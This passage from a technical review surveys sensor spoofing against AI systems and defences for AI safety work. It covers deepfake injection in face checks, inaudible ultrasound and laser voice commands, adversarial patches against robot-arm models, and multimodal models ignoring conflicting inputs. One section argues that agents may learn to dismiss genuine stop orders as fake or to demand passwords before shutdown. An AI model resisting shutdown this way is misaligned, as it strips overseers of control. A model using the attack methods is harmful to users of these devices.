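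Challenges require a response in the picture itself. The service might flash random colours on the phone's screen and look for their reflection on the applicant's face. With four colours and six flashes there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences, so an old recording has a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching. The sequence must be unpredictable, but many apps ask for the same routine of nodding, blinking and head-shaking, which an attacker can prepare in advance.

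A correct response proves that whatever produced the video could react to the challenge in time, which both a live person and a fast enough video generator can do. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 face-swapping tools and eight injection tools collected by April 2025. According to their documentation, only five of the face-swapping tools worked in real time. Most of the injection tools seemed unable to reliably defeat changing prompts and software integrity checks. These findings already looked out of date by November 2026. Zhang Xiaohan, a researcher at Fudan University, told 马 and colleagues that AI video now handles both head movements and coloured light well. When a member of staff watches the session, NIST requires random prompts, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face. These prompts still rule out old recordings, but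 they will provide less protection as generators improve.

The table compares the four defences, assuming that the keys are secret and the hardware is unaltered.

| Defence | Injected old recording | Face swap generated live and injected | Screen in front of a genuine camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device attestation | Stops it if approved software protects the whole path | Same | Does not stop it |
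| Signed capture with a fresh random number | Stops it | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| C2PA record from a trusted camera | Does not stop it if the recording has a valid record | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| Unpredictable challenge | Almost always stops it | Stops it only if the generator is too slow or makes mistakes | Same, if the screen shows a live face swap |

None of the four reliably stops someone from holding up a screen showing a good live face swap to a genuine camera. A liveness test might detect the screen, so the service still has to examine the picture. The assumption about hardware can also fail. Wang and colleagues showed that someone who alters a sensor before it goes into use can make it behave normally until an outside signal triggers false readings.

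Checks on the source can also reject honest people, such as someone whose old phone fails attestation. If honest users fail often, a failure is weak evidence of fraud, and a service that refused everyone who failed would lock out far more customers than impostors. NIST recommends offering a trained referee to people the automated checks reject. Zhang suggests that users turn on a second factor, such as a code sent to their phone. The code can't be used to tell whether the face is real, but an impostor with a perfect video would also need access to the victim's phone.

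## Microphones: inaudible commands and the problem of doubting an order

Voice assistants on phones, watches, loudspeakers and in cars usually wait for a wake word such as "Alexa", turn the speech that follows into text, and carry out the command, often without further checks. False audio can misinform a system about the world, as a false camera image can, but it can also contain commands that the system carries out. An agent therefore has good reason to doubt some of the commands it receives by microphone, but it might then also doubt a genuine order to stop.

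### How ultrasound and light become speech

The microphones in most phones and smart speakers work much like the pressure sensor in the first section: sound moves a thin membrane, and a small chip turns the movement into a voltage. Ideally the voltage would be proportional to the sound, but real components fall slightly short of this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, model the output as

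output = A·s + B·s²

where s is the incoming sound and A and B are constants. The squared term creates frequencies that the sound did not contain. If s consists of two tones, for example, the output includes a tone at the difference between their frequencies. Two tones that are both too high for people to hear can therefore put an audible tone into the recording, and more complicated ultrasound can put a whole sentence there. Microphones have a filter that removes ultrasound, but it comes after the stage that creates the new tones, and by then they lie in the same range as ordinary speech.

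Light can have a similar effect. In *Light Commands* (2020), Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues found that light of varying brightness produces a signal in the microphone's chip, and apparently also makes the membrane vibrate. When they covered the chip with opaque resin, light aimed at it no longer had any effect, but light aimed at the membrane still did. In both cases the speech recogniser receives an ordinary audio signal, although nobody in the room has said anything.

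### Two demonstrations, and what still works

Zhang and colleagues tested ultrasound on 16 models of phone, watch, computer, smart speaker and car, which used seven speech recognition systems between them. Nearly all of them accepted inaudible commands. The team started a video call, switched a phone to airplane mode and manipulated a car's navigation system. The range was only 2 to 175 centimetres, depending on the device, and noise made longer commands unreliable. A smartwatch carried out the airplane-mode command every time in office noise but only 30% of the time in street noise. One phone, the iPhone 6 Plus, responded to the wake phrase at 2 centimetres but not to the command that followed. The team attributed this resistance to the phone's microphone, which suggests better hardware can remove much of the problem.

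Light reached much further. All 17 devices that Sugawara and colleagues tested accepted commands, some at 110 metres, the length of the corridor. In another test, light from a tower 75 metres away passed through a closed double-glazed window. The attack needs a clear line of sight, so a phone in a pocket is a much harder target than a speaker on a window sill. The team informed the manufacturers before publishing.

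Those devices are now old, but the weakness persists. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that inaudible speech reached commercial language models that take spoken input.

Newer audio models can also be wrong about an accurate recording. In a test from *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026), a voice at the start of a clip asked whether that had been a car horn, though the clip contained no horn. When asked when the horn sounded, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered that it could be heard from 0:08 to 0:12. Across all the models tested, questions that assumed the missing sound was there produced more errors than questions that asked about it directly. Protecting the microphone would not have helped, because the error came from the model accepting a suggestion.

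### Defences and their test results

One way to detect an inaudible command is to look for traces in the recording. Zhang and colleagues noticed that speech recovered from ultrasound differs from normally recorded speech in part of the frequency range. They trained a simple classifier on ten recordings, and it correctly classified all 14 others they tested, seven of which were attacks. The test was very small, and every recording was of a synthetic voice saying "Hey Siri". A detector that caught only two attacks in three would still catch all seven about 6% of the time. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) reports that detectors of this kind give unstable results because microphones vary.

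A device with several microphones can detect inaudible commands by comparing how loud a sound is at each one. Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound as it travels, so its loudness varies differently across the microphones. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) reports that EarArray, a 2021 system that uses this difference, detected inaudible commands with 99.0% accuracy. That figure doesn't show how many genuine commands the system would reject, which matters a great deal for orders to stop.

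The comparison should be even easier with light, since a narrow beam hits one microphone while a real voice reaches them all. Every device that Sugawara and colleagues tested had more than one microphone, but none required their signals to agree. The team proposed such a check but did not build it, and warned that light hitting all the microphones at once could defeat it. That would be another common-mode failure.

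Other defences try to keep the false signal out. A barrier in front of the membrane can block a straight beam of light while sound travels around it, provided that the barrier also blocks infrared and ultraviolet. *SUAD* (2025) describes a device that emits inaudible sound to garble ultrasonic commands. In tests, the device blocked over 98% of attempts for each type of inaudible attack and did not interfere with ordinary wake commands played 100 times. It does not stop false commands that people can hear.

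Speaker verification checks whether the voice belongs to an authorised user. In 2020, the four phones and tablets tested in *Light Commands* applied this check only to the wake word, so one person could say "Hey Siri" and another could give the command. On each device, an off-the-shelf synthetic voice could also pass as the owner's. Smart speakers from Google and Amazon had even weaker checks, which stopped an unrecognised voice from buying anything but not from unlocking a door. *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* (2024) reported that Alexa processed commands assembled from small samples of a person's unrelated speech, even where an app compared the voice with the authorised user's. Voice checks will probably get weaker as speech synthesis improves, unless they test something other than how the voice sounds.

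The last common defence is to ask for confirmation before doing anything consequential. A PIN works if nobody overhears it and the device limits wrong guesses, but one smart lock in the 2020 tests had no limit. Some systems required a PIN for the front door but not for the garage. Sugawara and colleagues suggest a simple random question, which an attacker behind a closed window can't hear and so can't answer. Some phone apps required the user to unlock the phone first, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the microphone. Each of these steps makes the assistant slower to use, so designers have a reason to save them for commands that could do real harm.

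### When the command is "stop"

Delays and false rejections are a nuisance when somebody wants to unlock a door, but dangerous when somebody wants to stop a machine. A worker who shouts at a robot arm to stop may be hoarse, frightened, partly drowned out by noise and unknown to the system. All of these make the voice seem less genuine, though the order is no less urgent.

A good detector does not solve this, because fake stop orders are presumably rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one stop order in 10,000 is fake, and that a detector flags 99% of the fakes and 1% of the genuine orders. A machine that ignored every flagged order would ignore about 101 genuine orders for each fake it blocked.

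Barriers and devices like the one in *SUAD* largely avoid this problem because they work on the signal before it becomes a command and don't evaluate individual orders. But they can't block every false command, so the agent still needs a policy for the orders that reach it.

### Strong evidence to act, little or none to stop

The usual answer is to treat the two kinds of order differently, by weighing costs as in the car's decision to brake for a doubtful obstacle. If ignoring a genuine order costs L and obeying a fake one does harm H, the agent should obey when the probability p that the order is genuine satisfies

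p > H / (H + L)

The table applies this to some invented costs.

| Order | Loss if the agent ignores a genuine one | Harm if it obeys a fake one | Probability needed to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Unlock the front door | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Stop moving | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Start again after a stop | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

An agent that is 90% sure an order is genuine should therefore obey it if the order is to stop, but not if it is to unlock the door. The last row matters because an attacker could otherwise cancel a genuine order to stop by imitating an order to carry on.

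With these stakes, the agent should obey even a very doubtful stop order. If attackers sent half of all stop orders, an order flagged by the detector above would still have a 1% chance of being genuine, ten times the 0.1% needed to justify obeying it. But if two such detectors flag the same order and the agent treats them as independent, its estimate falls to about 0.01%, and under the formula it should keep going.

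This is a reason to prefer a flat rule, under which the agent stops whenever it seems to have been told to stop, and only then checks who gave the order. The calculation is only as good as the agent's estimate of p, and people often want to stop a machine precisely because its estimates have gone wrong. The two detectors may also not be independent, since one noisy room can confuse both. And if training rewards an agent only for finishing its task, concluding that a stop order is fake lets it finish, so training could make it more likely to doubt stop orders without anyone intending this.

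Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models is a current example of a flat rule. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that models must never resist correction or shutdown and must regard any violation of the code as a failure. The second requirement is meant to discourage them from going to dangerous lengths to complete a task, and it would also remove some of the incentive to explain an order away. Microsoft published the draft in September 2026 for six weeks of public comment. According to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026), it is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, so it is not yet evidence that training can make models follow such a rule.

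The rule "never resist shutdown" must also define whose orders count. A model that demands a password before it shuts down might be protecting its owner from a prankster, or it might be resisting. If it shuts down first and asks for the password before restarting, no one has to decide which.

### The price of an easy stop

The obvious objection is that anyone who can imitate an authorised voice can halt the machine. If the agent stops without checking voices, anyone it can hear can halt it, and so can someone using ultrasound or light. Some attackers only want a halt, like those who use false obstacles to stop a self-driving car. One false stop in a warehouse may waste a minute's work, but a false stop every minute would close the warehouse.

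Restoring the voice check would not help much. Synthetic voices have repeatedly passed such checks, and the system would reject a visitor trapped under a robot arm.

A harder objection is that stopping can itself be dangerous. A car that halts in a motorway lane may cause a collision. If a false stop does as much harm as a missed one, the formula requires 50% confidence and the asymmetry disappears. Designers can often restore it by making "stop" mean moving to a safe state prepared in advance, such as pulling over or lowering a load to the ground. An aircraft in flight can't immediately reach such a state, so a spoken order to stop makes little sense there.

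A separate physical control helps with both the attack and the agent's doubts. A button that directly cuts the power to a robot's motors bypasses the microphone, the speech recogniser and the agent's judgement, so ultrasound can't trigger it and the agent can't dismiss it as fake. The button also makes spoken stops less critical. If false voices keep halting a warehouse robot, the operators can turn off spoken stops for a while and station somebody at the button. Without a button, they would have to either put up with the false stops or have no way to halt the robot.

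For this to work, the button has to be wired independently of the agent's software. If it only sends a message that the software interprets, the agent can doubt it like any other sensor reading. Someone also has to be close enough to press it, so an attacker can't press it from another building, but a malicious person nearby can. For an agent that exists only as software, the nearest equivalent is a control outside the model, such as a way to shut down the computers it runs on.

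Physical controls can also stop a machine that can't hear an order, which no rule about believing orders can do. An attacker can keep a machine running without imitating anyone, by making enough noise to drown out a real shout to stop. Some machines avoid this problem by running only while an operator holds down a handle, so letting go stops them.

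## Robot arms: training on corrupted images, or checking the camera against the joints

A robot arm may receive commands through a microphone and find objects with cameras, so the false sounds and images described in the last two sections can mislead it too. Unlike a phone or smart speaker, it also has proprioception, which means it senses the position and movement of its own joints. A light shone into the camera or a printed pattern left on the table does not change the joint readings.

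To protect robot arms, one research team trained an arm's software on corrupted images so that it would complete its task despite them. Another team left the software unchanged and added a test that compares the camera image with the joint readings.

### From pictures and words to movement

Both teams worked with vision-language-action models (VLAs), the robot-controlling networks from the first section. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. One camera typically views the whole table and another is mounted on the robot's wrist. An image encoder divides each picture into a grid and converts each cell into a list of numbers. Speech recognition software turns a spoken instruction into text, which the model also converts into numbers. A language model combines all of this and produces a code for the next action.

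A decoder then translates the code into movement. Both teams tested OpenVLA and π0, which do this differently. In OpenVLA, the language model picks each part of the movement from a fixed set of values. In π0, the decoder starts with random numbers and reshapes them step by step into a smooth series of movements. A controller drives the motors, the cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats. One false picture can put the arm in an unfamiliar position, which makes the next decision harder even if the camera has recovered.

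Vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn mainly by imitation. The training data pairs camera recordings with the movements a person made while operating the arm, and training adjusts the model until its movements match the person's. If the cameras worked properly during every recording, training doesn't reward the model for detecting a false image.

### Eight attacks on four models

Lu and colleagues recreated eight known attacks in LIBERO, a widely used simulator for robot arms. Six corrupt the camera image by blinding the camera, projecting a false pattern, adding coloured stripes (in two ways), stitching parts of the picture together wrongly, or blurring it. The other two use the inaudible microphone signals described in the previous section, one to drown out the instruction and the other to add a false one.

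The four models differed greatly. Across LIBERO's four task sets, OpenVLA completed an average of about 77% of tasks without an attack and almost none with medium blur. The same blur lowered π0's average only from 94% to 89%.

Lu and colleagues suggest that π0 and a related model, π0-fast, may have memorised which movements go with which scene and instruction. The microphone results show that a model can succeed without the information it is supposed to need. With no instruction, a third model, OpenVLA-OFT, still completed 98% of the tasks in a set where each scene has only one instruction, but 10% in a set where the same scene can have several. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, cite similar evidence from another benchmark, where four leading models fell from at least 90% success to nearly zero after small changes to the tasks or the positions of objects.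 A model that repeats a memorised movement may still succeed when its camera image is corrupted, but only if everything is where it was in training.

The team then attacked a real arm that had to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. Each model had ten trials per condition, or 60 across the six camera attacks.

| Condition | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
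| Six camera attacks | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Instruction drowned out | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| False instruction added | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Under attack, the real arm dropped objects, hit things, picked up the wrong object or moved erratically. Lu and colleagues say these trials agree strongly with the simulation. The attacks worked in both, but the real arm did much worse. Under the strongest blinding attack, π0-fast completed 61% of tasks in simulation but failed all ten trials on the real arm. Ten trials can't measure a success rate precisely, since an arm that succeeds 25% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. But even a 25% success rate would be far below 61%.

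The last row of the table is hard to interpret because the false instruction told the arm not to move. π0 "succeeded" nine times by ignoring it, and would probably ignore the same words from its operator. OpenVLA-OFT, which its designers built to follow instructions more closely, obeyed it and failed every time. As argued in the previous section, wrongly obeying an order to stop is usually better than wrongly ignoring one.

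### Training on corrupted images

As a defence, Lu and colleagues used adversarial training. Its usual goal is to find the model weights w that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over φ of loss( f(T(x, φ)), y ) ]

Here x is a picture, y the correct movement, T(x, φ) the picture after a corruption φ, and f the model with weights w. The goal is for the model to do as well as possible when each picture receives the worst corruption on a permitted list. Watanabe and colleagues note that finding the worst corruption takes too much computation with a VLA, so they drew corruptions at random. Lu and colleagues also chose at random. They trained first on clean data, then mixed in corrupted data at a rate of 0.3, using all six camera attacks at varying strengths.

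The table gives success rates in simulation for medium-strength attacks, averaged over the four sets of tasks.

| Camera attack | OpenVLA before | OpenVLA after | OpenVLA-OFT before | OpenVLA-OFT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 74% | 97% | 96% |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 70% | 95% | 97% |
| Projected pattern | 42% | 45% | 96% | 96% |
| Coloured stripes from a laser | 24% | 68% | 90% | 96% |
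| Coloured stripes from interference | 43% | 62% | 96% | 96% |
| Wrongly stitched picture | 4% | 16% | 75% | 93% |
| Blur | 0% | 44% | 68% | 97% |

The gains are large where the original model did badly, except against the projected pattern. Lu and colleagues report that the training lowers performance on clean data by about 3%. That matches OpenVLA's loss, but the average loss across all four models in their results is only 1.4 percentage points. A loss that small makes the training clearly worthwhile for a robot that may face these attacks.

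However, the test used the same six kinds of attack as the training, so it doesn't show how the retrained models would handle other kinds. Other studies suggest that such training gives little protection against disturbances it didn't cover. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues tested VLAs with 17 disturbances to images, instructions, surroundings and movements. Models trained to tolerate disturbed images gained no robustness to the other kinds.

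*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison between OpenVLA-OFT and a version with extra training on altered scenes, using simulated faults in the robot's own hardware. With the camera twisted on its mount, the version with extra training succeeded 87% of the time and the original 70%. When a calibration error rotated the arm's movements but left the picture unchanged, the version with extra training succeeded 66% of the time and the original 67%.

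Training on a wider range of disturbances helps. Guo and colleagues trained against disturbed inputs and movements, using an algorithm that searched for the most harmful kind of disturbance. Average success across the 17 disturbances rose by 12.6 percentage points for π0 and 10.4 for OpenVLA, but the designers still had to think of the disturbances in advance.

### When the robot learns to ignore colour

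A model can also become robust by ignoring something it needs. Watanabe and colleagues found that SmolVLA, a small VLA, failed every simulated task under a spotlight chosen to disrupt it as much as possible. After they retrained it on images with randomly altered colours, brightness and sharpness, it succeeded 79% of the time in one set of tasks, both in ordinary light and under the spotlight.

Testing both versions on greyscale images revealed a weakness in a defence that had otherwise looked completely successful. The original model's success rate in that set fell from 81% to zero. The retrained model scored 80%, slightly more than it did with colour, so it had apparently learned to rely on shape and position alone. The ordinary test scores didn't show this because standard LIBERO tasks rarely require telling apart two objects of the same shape by colour.

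In normal light, retraining made a real robot arm worse at picking up whichever ball, red or blue, it was told to. The original model succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials and the retrained one in 48.8%, which is about how often a robot choosing at random would pick the right ball. Picking the wrong colour accounted for 90% of the retrained model's failures.

The remedy was to leave hue alone while still altering brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour saturation. SmolVLA then succeeded in 95% of trials in normal light and 89% under the spotlight. A larger model, π0.5, succeeded in only 51% in normal light with the same training, and every failure involved the wrong colour. It had done no better before the training, so it had no ability to tell the colours apart for the training to preserve.

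*Phantom Menace* has no comparable test of what information its retrained models had stopped using. An inspection robot that has learned to ignore coloured stripes might also overlook a striped warning label. More selective training might reduce this risk. *Sensing Which Modality Matters* (2026) describes a method that estimates how relevant each sensor is at each moment, then trains the model to ignore changes in the irrelevant sensors and to manage with a single relevant one. In simulation, success rose from 9.4% to 16.5% when irrelevant sensors were corrupted, and from 2.8% to 6.1% when only one informative sensor was intact. These are large relative gains, but the robot still failed most of the time.

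### Checking the camera against the joints

Many VLAs receive joint readings along with the pictures, so they could detect a mismatch between the two, but they seem to make little use of the readings while the camera works. Cui and colleagues added errors to the hand position reported to eight models. At the middle of five severity levels, the average success rate was 93.1%, compared with 93.2% without errors, so the models apparently located the arm by sight.

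Other models lean toward the joint readings instead. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) finds that a model can learn less from the images because joint readings give it an easier way to reduce the training error. Training a model on both sources therefore doesn't ensure that it compares them.

In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Li and Xu (2026) make the comparison outside the model's own decision process. They study adversarial patches, printed patterns that make a network misread an accurate picture, as in the first section's example of a mislabelled object. The most worrying patches work on many tasks, including ones the attacker has never seen. Wang and colleagues found that these patches all disturb how the model represents the robot itself. Some look like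 a second robot to the model, while others make the real arm harder to recognise.

The software first works out where the arm should appear in the picture. It calculates the position of the wrist and gripper from the joint readings and the manufacturer's 3D model of the arm. It then uses the camera's known position and lens to mark the grid cells of the picture that the wrist and gripper should cover.

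It then uses the VLA's own image features to find where the arm appears to be. Wang and colleagues used clean training images to measure which features are typical of the robot and which of the background. For cell k in a new picture, with features zₖ, the software calculates

Rₖ = D_B(zₖ) − D_R(zₖ)

D_R is the squared distance between these features and typical robot features, scaled by how much robot features normally vary. D_B is the same measure for the background. The difference between satellite and inertial positions was scaled in a similar way. A high Rₖ means the cell looks more like robot than background. The software converts the Rₖ values into weights wₖ that add up to 1, giving the most robot-like cells the most weight.

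The alarm score measures how far this weight lies from the cells where the arm should be:

score = √(Σ wₖ·dₖ²)

where dₖ is the distance from cell k to the nearest marked cell. Suppose 99% of the weight is on marked cells and 1% is two cells away. The score is √(0.01 × 4) = 0.2. If a patch attracts 30% of the weight to a spot ten cells away, the score rises to √(0.3 × 100), or about 5.5. (These figures are invented.)

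When the score passes a threshold, the software finds the parts of the picture that contributed most to it, excluding the area where the arm should be. It hides those parts from the rest of the image encoder's processing, a few at a time, until the score drops or the software reaches a limit. The VLA then chooses a movement from what remains. Wang and colleagues did not need to retrain the VLA or use any examples of attacks. They added patches of random noise to clean pictures and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of these pictures raised an alarm.

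### How well the check works

AUROC, a common measure for detectors, is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked picture above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In simulation, the check's average AUROC ranged from 0.974 to 0.999 on OpenVLA and from 0.950 to 0.998 on π0, depending on the attack.

Detectors that used only the camera image did about as well as the joint check against some patches, and one did slightly better against those aimed at π0. They did much worse when the team added a natural-looking image of a second robot arm. On OpenVLA, the best of them scored 0.781 and the other four were close to guessing, while the joint check scored 0.974. A system has reason to suspect the second arm only if it has evidence, such as joint readings, that the real one is elsewhere.

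The table shows average success in simulation. OpenVLA was tested with seven kinds of patch and π0 with three, two of which did π0 little harm on most tasks.

| Condition | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, defended | π0, no defence | π0, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68% | 68% | 92% | 92% |
| Adversarial patches | 1% | 63% | 60% | 91% |
| Image of a second arm | 4% | 60% | 45% | 83% |

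Wang and colleagues also tested a real arm, which had to put a toy duck in a bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. With the defence, the software detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials and the arm succeeded in 16. The test covered one patch and one task, but the improvement is too large to attribute to chance.

At the chosen threshold, the check caught 97.8% of attacked pictures on OpenVLA and raised a false alarm on 1.7% of clean ones. At that rate, a task with 200 pictures would have about three false alarms, so few tasks would run without interruption if every alarm stopped the arm. The defence instead hides a small part of the one picture, which helps explain why it left success on clean pictures unchanged. The same question of how a machine should respond to a possible sensor error came up in the lidar section, but a car has no response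 this mild.

The team also made two adaptive attacks. One left the robot's features mostly undisturbed, and the other used full knowledge of the alarm score to keep it low. In both cases, patches that did serious harm still disturbed the model's view of the robot enough for the check to work. When the attacker tried harder to avoid this disturbance, the patch eventually did no more harm than random noise.

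This is stronger evidence than a test against attackers who don't know about the defence. But the defenders designed both attacks, which were variants of one kind of patch aimed at one model in one set of tasks. The results suggest that this type of attack depends on disturbing the robot's image, though an attacker could still choose a different target.

### What the check takes on trust

Wang and colleagues say that their method does not cover attacks on how the model perceives objects other than the arm. A pattern might make the model misjudge where a cup is without affecting its view of the arm. The score would then stay low even though the gripper missed the cup. The team expects such attacks to be harder to reuse, because the attacker needs to know about the task and its objects. That may not be much protection in a factory where an arm does the same task all day.

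The check also assumes the joint readings are accurate. If a joint sensor were faulty, the software would mark the wrong part of the picture and raise an alarm, but then hide parts of a good image. As with the two sensors on the redesigned 737 MAX, a disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong.

In the experiment by Cui and colleagues, only the VLA received the false hand position, while the controller that drove the motors still had the true joint values. When they instead put errors of 2 cm into the controller's own estimate, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 96% to 47%. A real joint fault could affect the controller, the VLA and the check together, which would be a common-mode failure.

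The check also depends on the camera staying in its calibrated position, so it can detect when the camera has moved. If someone knocks the camera, the arm no longer appears where the old calibration predicts. In simulation, the check detected a 3° turn with an AUROC of 0.849 on OpenVLA, and a 5° turn with 0.948. The method can therefore find accidental faults as well as attacks. But hiding parts of the image won't correct the calibration, and the score alone doesn't distinguish a fault from an attack.

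A frozen image should also conflict with the joint readings, because the arm moves while its picture stays still. Wang and colleagues suggest that the check could reveal a delayed camera, but they tested only a shifted one. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Blackout vs. Freeze* why detecting a frozen image would be useful. They gave two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T, either a black image or the last image before a fault. When the fault affected the camera that views the whole scene, π0.5 succeeded 29% of the time and GR00T 52% with a black image, but both succeeded less than 10% of the time with a frozen one.

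A frozen picture is more dangerous than a black one because it looks normal. At first the arm moved almost as it did with a working camera, but its movements became increasingly wrong as the picture went out of date. When the wrist camera froze at the start of a task, π0.5 pressed hard on something for a sustained period in 36% of trials, but it never did so with a black image. The difference is similar to that between spoofing and jamming, though no attacker is involved here.

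In the same study, joint readings did help a VLA directly when a camera image was black. With a black wrist image, π0.5 succeeded in 21% of one set of simulated tasks when it had joint readings, and in none without them. With a frozen image, success stayed near zero either way. On a real arm with a black scene image, it succeeded in nine of ten trials with joint readings and in none without, though in two of the nine successes the arm touched something it shouldn't have.

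Suh and colleagues also trained models on black images, much as Lu and colleagues trained theirs on corrupted ones. The success rate rose in some conditions, but in some the arm hit or disturbed other objects more often. A defence that keeps a robot working with impaired vision can therefore make it less safe than if it had stopped. *Phantom Menace* compares its retrained models only by task success, which would not show whether they caused more of these collisions.

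### What each robot represents

The two defences' success rates aren't comparable, because the teams tested them against different attacks. But the defences differ clearly in what they let the robot report about its sensors.

After adversarial training, the VLA still outputs only movements. It does not report the camera's condition, so a maintenance crew would not learn from it that a laser was hitting the lens. Part of the network may respond to corrupted images, but the training does not require this, and no other part of the robot can use that response. However, this approach needs no threshold or second sensor.

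The visual-proprioceptive check produces an explicit sign of trouble, which software could log or send to an operator. It is still far from the sensor model in the first section. The score is a distance, not a probability that the camera is wrong. Each picture is scored separately, so a hundred alarms in a row are treated the same as a hundred scattered ones. The robot also treats every disagreement as a sign that something in the picture is false.

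A fuller model would include several explanations for a mismatch between the camera and the joints, such as a patch in view, a knocked camera, a frozen image or a faulty joint sensor. It would track how likely each one is over time. A patch might produce a false arm in one spot, while a knocked camera would shift the whole scene for the rest of the day. The robot could then mask part of the image in the first case and ask for recalibration in the second. Somebody would have to supply the probabilities, which is the difficulty the first section described.

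The methods could also work together. Training might help the robot tolerate mild corruption while the check flagged contradictions between the camera and the joints. But if training made the image features less sensitive to corruption, the check might have less to detect. Neither team tested the combination.

### Passing doubt on to the planner

Detecting a false picture is only useful if the result reaches the part of the robot that decides what to do, and several publications from 2026 recommend passing it on. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that an estimate combined from several sensors should carry its provenance (which sensor each part came from), its age, its uncertainty and any disagreement between sources. A planner with this information could look again from another angle, touch the object, slow down or ask a person. The paper also warns that several sensors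 may share a clock, a power supply or a calibration, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, make a similar recommendation for robots that predict the results of their actions before moving. They say the robot's estimate of its surroundings should come with its uncertainty and provenance, and high uncertainty should trigger caution. They add that any safety monitor must be independent of the prediction model, because otherwise both can rely on the same false estimate, and the monitor will approve a dangerous plan.

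The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from sensors to every source of information. A sign on a wall should not have the same influence over a robot's actions as an order from its owner, even if the words are the same. The planner therefore needs to track where each piece of information came from and what that source is allowed to change.

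These proposals come from surveys and a design framework that include no experiments, but researchers have built some of the parts. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put a book on a shelf. A radio behind the gripper causes its vision model to classify the book as already held. An ordinary planner would send the robot to the shelf, where it would detect the mistake. The proposed system instead passes the vision model's probabilities to the planner, which can plan for the possibility that the gripper is empty.

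*LM-X* (2026) describes a VLA trained to predict how uncertain its own movements are and to use that prediction in control, whereas the book-and-shelf planner deals with uncertainty about the scene. *SentryVLA* (2026) uses uncertainty to guide the choice of actions and also monitors the state. A model could still give a confident answer when its camera has frozen, because the old picture may be perfectly clear.

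Working designs already implement the uncertainty part of the proposal, but none of these studies tests whether a planner makes better decisions when it also receives provenance and disagreement between sensors. The MATE system in the first section comes closest because it continually estimates how much to trust each source, but its measured benefit was in tracking objects, not in choosing actions.

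There is also little of the research needed to settle the question. Of the 58 attack studies in the survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues, 29 involve cameras and other perception sensors, and only four directly involve the robot's estimate of its surroundings, its location or its joint positions. The review of prediction-based robots found no reusable set of tests that falsifies the readings of several sensors and measures the effect on the robot's later predictions. Without such tests, a designer can't know whether giving the planner an estimate of sensor uncertainty would prevent collisions or mainly make the robot keep stopping to look again.

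## Multimodal language models: what they say when their inputs disagree

The robot models in the last section output only movements, so they can't report that a camera and a joint sensor disagree. Multimodal language models take in pictures, sound and text and answer in words, so they could point out that a photo shows a dog while the recording that comes with it is of a cat. In tests published in 2026, most models instead answered from one source without mentioning the conflict, and which source they used depended heavily on the test.

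### Three sources, three answers

In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 8,000 of these conflicts. Each combines a picture, a sound clip and a written sentence that point to three different answers, such as a dog, a cat and a sheep. An open question follows, worded not to favour looking, listening or reading. The topics are animals, emotions, environments and music.

For example, the picture is either a photo of a cat or an image of a sentence saying there is a cat. The sound is either a recording of a cat or a synthetic voice saying there is a cat. The team used the same 2,000 sets of three answers in all four combinations of picture and sound, so they could measure how much the form of the evidence mattered.

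The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5, Gemma 4 E4B and Gemini 3 Flash. All but Gemini are fairly small models that anyone can download, so the strongest current systems may behave differently. The five models and four combinations made 20 conditions. Another language model labeled the answers, and the researchers agreed with 97.1% of the 800 labels they checked.

In 18 of the 20 conditions, the most common response was to follow the picture, often in more than 60% of answers. Both exceptions involved Qwen2.5-Omni and pictures of sentences. Sound usually had the least influence. The picture came first in the main test, and this order explains part of the result. When every source was a claim in words, Gemma followed the picture 76% of the time if the picture came first and 17% if it came second. The preference for photos depended less on order. Both retested models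 still followed photos most often when results were averaged over all six orders.

In most conditions, most models acknowledged the conflict in fewer than 10% of their answers. They did so most often when all three sources were claims in words. The rate was then 60% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 14% for MiniCPM-o, 12% for Gemini, 7% for Gemma and under 2% for Qwen3-Omni.

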